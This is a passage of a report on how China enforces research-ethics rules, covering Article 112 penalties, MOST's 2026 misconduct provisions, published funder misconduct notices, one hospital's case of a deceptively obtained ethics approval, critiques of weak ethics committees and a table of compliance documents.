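The most relevant one is the *Law of the People's Republic of China on Scientific and Technological Progress* (2021), in force since 1 January 2022. Article 103 requires organisations to carry out ethics review, and Article 107 bans research that violates scientific ethics. The penalties for such research are in Article 112 and depend on the case:

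- **In any case,** the violator receives an order to put things right.
- **If there are public research funds or illegal gains,** the department also stops the work, recovers the funds and confiscates the gains.
- **In serious cases,** the department publicises the violation, imposes administrative penalties, and bars the violator for a period from publicly funded research and from applying for permits for the activity concerned. The people directly responsible face penalties too.

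The English versions translate the first of these differently. CSET has an order to make "restitution", which sounds like repayment, while the version on the National People's Congress site has "rectification", which is closer to the Chinese. However, only CSET's version shows that the researcher's employer, as well as the department, can issue the order.

Article 112 expressly provides for fines for fabricating results or trading in papers, but for ethics breaches it mentions only administrative penalties "according to law". Officials would probably need a second law, such as the one on personal information, to fine a company for unethical research. Article 115 allows for this.

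Article 112 may also not cover an organisation that skipped the review of a harmless project, because the organisation could argue that it broke a procedure but did nothing unethical. Article 113, which covers breaches of the management rules for research, seems a better fit. It allows warnings, public criticism and the recovery of public funds, and in serious cases a temporary ban on publicly funded work.

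These penalties affect universities and hospitals most, because they depend on public grants. A funding ban matters less to a software company that takes no public money and needs no permit, though the company could still lose its illegal gains and be harmed by the publicity.

### MOST's 2026 provisions on misconduct

MOST's general rules on misconduct are the *科学技术活动违规行为调查处理规定* (2026), or provisions on investigating and handling violations in science and technology activities. MOST revised them on 6 February 2026 as Order No. 24, and they took effect on 20 March. They replaced the *科学技术活动违规行为处理暂行规定* (2020), which named two ethics violations: an organisation failing to carry out a required ethics review, and a researcher breaching ethics norms.

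The 2026 provisions do not include unethical research in their lists of violations. Article 47 instead places it among the illegal acts that authorities must handle under the law, and allows them to use the provisions' procedures to investigate it. MOST therefore now treats unethical research as a breach of law, but the penalty has become harder to predict. Under the 2020 version, an organisation that skipped an ethics review could lose access to public research money for up to two years, for two to five years, or for longer, depending on the damage. The 2026 provisions keep a similar scale for the violations they list, but Article 112 of the law gives the length of a ban only as "a certain period".

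Some ethics cases can still come under the 2026 lists as other violations. Using a forged approval to win a grant is deception in a project application, which is a listed violation. Misusing AI to fabricate project documents is also listed, as a new entry in 2026. For a researcher, this misuse of AI always leads to a funding ban, while deception in an application requires one only if it causes considerable harm or costs the state at least 300,000 yuan.

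The 2026 provisions also add some procedures missing from the 2023 Measures. A complaint must identify the suspect and the facts, and include evidence or leads that officials can check. The department has 15 working days to decide whether to take the case and six months to finish it, which can be extended by up to six more. Investigators can inspect laboratories and original data. The accused can respond before the decision and, after receiving it, can ask for a review within 15 days or go to court. Authorities "may" follow these procedures in ethics cases, so a complainant can't count on the deadlines.

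### What the public record contains

Under Article 39 of the provisions, the department must publish a decision, leaving out secrets and private information, if the violation had a wide impact and attracted much public attention. Other decisions go to the offender and the offender's employer or supervising authority. The public might therefore never learn that a university had punished a researcher for skipping ethics review, even if the department knew.

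A web search in December 2026 found no national or provincial count of registered ethics committees. The search did not cover inspections, so it does not show how often officials carry them out.

The National Natural Science Foundation of China, a major state funder of research, regularly publishes its misconduct cases. Its second batch for 2025, *案件通报（2025年第2批）*, came out on 13 June 2025. The notice describes 21 cases involving 25 people, and none concerns ethics review. Twelve are about plagiarised grant applications. The other nine concern papers: five involve traded experimental data, one bought papers, and three faked images or other falsification. The foundation based the penalties on its own misconduct rules, and the notice doesn't mention the 2023 Measures. Li (2025), in *Researchers penalized for selling data, plagiarizing grant applications*, reports the same totals.

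Little can be concluded from that zero, because violations of the Measures had little time to get into this batch. In eight of the nine cases about papers, the papers came out between 2017 and 2021, before the Measures existed. All the funding bans in the batch began on 19 July 2024, less than eight months after the Measures took effect. The foundation published the notice almost eleven months after the bans began, so later violations may take a year or more to become public.

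Other notices have a similar mix of offences. The foundation's first batch of 2025 opens with a grant reviewer who broke the reviewing rules and an applicant who tried to get confidential information about a review. Its first notice of 2026 includes a ghostwritten application and many plagiarised ones (国家自然科学基金委员会, 2026). The three entries in Shanghai's extract from the 2026 cases concern lobbying reviewers, trading data and plagiarism.

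The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) seldom names offenders itself. When it published five violations in applications for state research funds, four of which were plagiarism, Zheng called this "a rare move" in *China's science ministry names and shames 10 for misconduct*.

### One penalty for a fraudulent ethics approval

Two more web searches, one aimed at health commission notices, turned up only one penalty for a false ethics approval. A hospital in Sichuan found that an author surnamed Wang had obtained ethics approval by deception and violated authorship rules. The case appears in *学术不端典型案例*, a collection of misconduct cases on Guangxi Medical University's website.

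The hospital barred Wang from publicly funded research for ten years, and from awards and promotions for six. It cancelled a senior medical title that Wang had applied for in March 2025, announced the case to all staff and entered Wang in the national database of serious research dishonesty. The hospital punished both offences together, so it's impossible to tell how much of the penalties was for the false approval.

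The hospital relied on *科研失信行为调查处理规则*, the rules on research dishonesty that MOST and 21 other bodies issued in August 2022, rather than on the 2023 Measures. The 2022 rules count obtaining ethics approval by deception as research dishonesty, so they cover the same conduct as the first item in Article 47 of the Measures. They give an employer specific penalties to impose, which may be why the hospital chose them.

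These searches and notices revealed no penalty that cites the 2023 Measures. Such penalties may well exist, since employers handle many cases internally and departments can keep most decisions private. But companies have no published example to show them what usually happens to violators.

### Evidence from committees and officials

A Chinese commentary on the Measures, published by 周 and colleagues in a medical ethics journal in May 2024, describes committees that stamp grant applications without a real review because the deadlines leave no time for one. Some projects aren't reviewed after they win funding either. According to the article, most research institutes and companies working on AI had no committee, and some organisations that knew they needed one deliberately avoided setting it up.

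The article is not a survey, and some of its evidence is older than the Measures. It cites a 2021 paper on publicly funded research for the stamped applications, and a 2023 study of 11 provinces, also published before the Measures, for the complaint that organisations value fast reviews over good ones. These sources show the problems the Measures were meant to solve, but can't show whether the Measures have solved them. Hunan's 2025 rules, with a light check before the application and a fuller one after the award, look like an attempt to deal with the stamping.

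周 and colleagues consider it unrealistic to rely on researchers and their organisations to report listed projects, because researchers avoid review, deliberately or not, and badly run organisations report late or not at all. They also expect standards to vary between expert panels while the system is new. They think hospitals have too many supervisors and may have to enter the same project in both the health authorities' system and MOST's. Their proposed remedies include coordinated inspections, regional committees for small institutes and tougher punishment.

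They also report that Sichuan's science department had asked organisations to nominate specialists for a provincial pool of ethics experts, and that Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Zhejiang and Jiangsu were assembling teams for expert reconsideration and related work.

For *区域科技伦理治理的实践经验、问题及对策*, 杨 and 刘 (2024) held discussions and interviews with organisations responsible for research ethics in Sichuan, asked Hunan's authorities about their methods, and drew on West China Hospital's experience of reviewing clinical research. They recommend getting more organisations to set up committees, giving local supervisors better rules and tools, and trying out regional review centres. This suggests that in 2024 Sichuan was still short of both committees and means of supervision. The abstract doesn't give the number of interviews or any rate of compliance, so the study can't show how common these gaps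 were. Sichuan's science programme helped fund the study.

### Are the standards too vague to enforce?

Jiang Xiaojuan, a professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued more broadly in November 2026 that research ethics in China lacks action rather than consensus. Jiang was speaking at the first conference of the new national ethics society. Science and Technology Daily's *凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理* (2026) reports that technology changes faster than the rules, and that the principles are hard to apply because they have no concrete measures.

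The official system is designed to rely on the judgement of each organisation's own ethics committee, backed by outside committees and expert panels. The 2023 Measures also encourage regional review centres to provide further support. This approach has an advantage for new technology, because a numerical limit on algorithmic bias, for example, could be out of date within a year or make no sense for a different product.

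Jiang's remedy is compatible with self-review. Markets, society and citizens would share the work of governance, while the government would take charge of the most important prohibitions. The disagreement is about how much guidance reviewers need, and the criticism seems right on that point. Without agreed tests, officials can punish a failure to get approval but will struggle to show that an approval was wrong.

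### Documents that would show compliance

Only account holders can use the registration platform, so a partner or investor should ask the organisation for most of the documents below before signing a contract.

| Document | What it would show | Can an outsider see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Review rules and procedures | The organisation has a review system | Yes, they should be public |
| Committee charter and current member list | The committee has enough members and the right expertise | On request |
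| Platform record with its status, and the latest annual reports | The organisation has filed what Articles 43 to 45 require | On request |
| Written agreement with an outside committee or service centre, if it uses one | Someone capable reviews the work | On request |
| Application, dated decision and record of the vote | The committee approved this project before it began | On request, perhaps with trade secrets removed |
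| Reasons for treating the project as listed or unlisted | The committee considered the reconsideration list | On request |
| The competent department's reply, or proof of an Article 34 exemption | A listed project passed its second review or didn't need one | On request |
| Follow-up reviews | The committee kept checking, every 12 months or every six for listed projects | On request |
| Published penalty notices | Whether an authority has publicly punished the organisation | Yes, but a clean record proves little |
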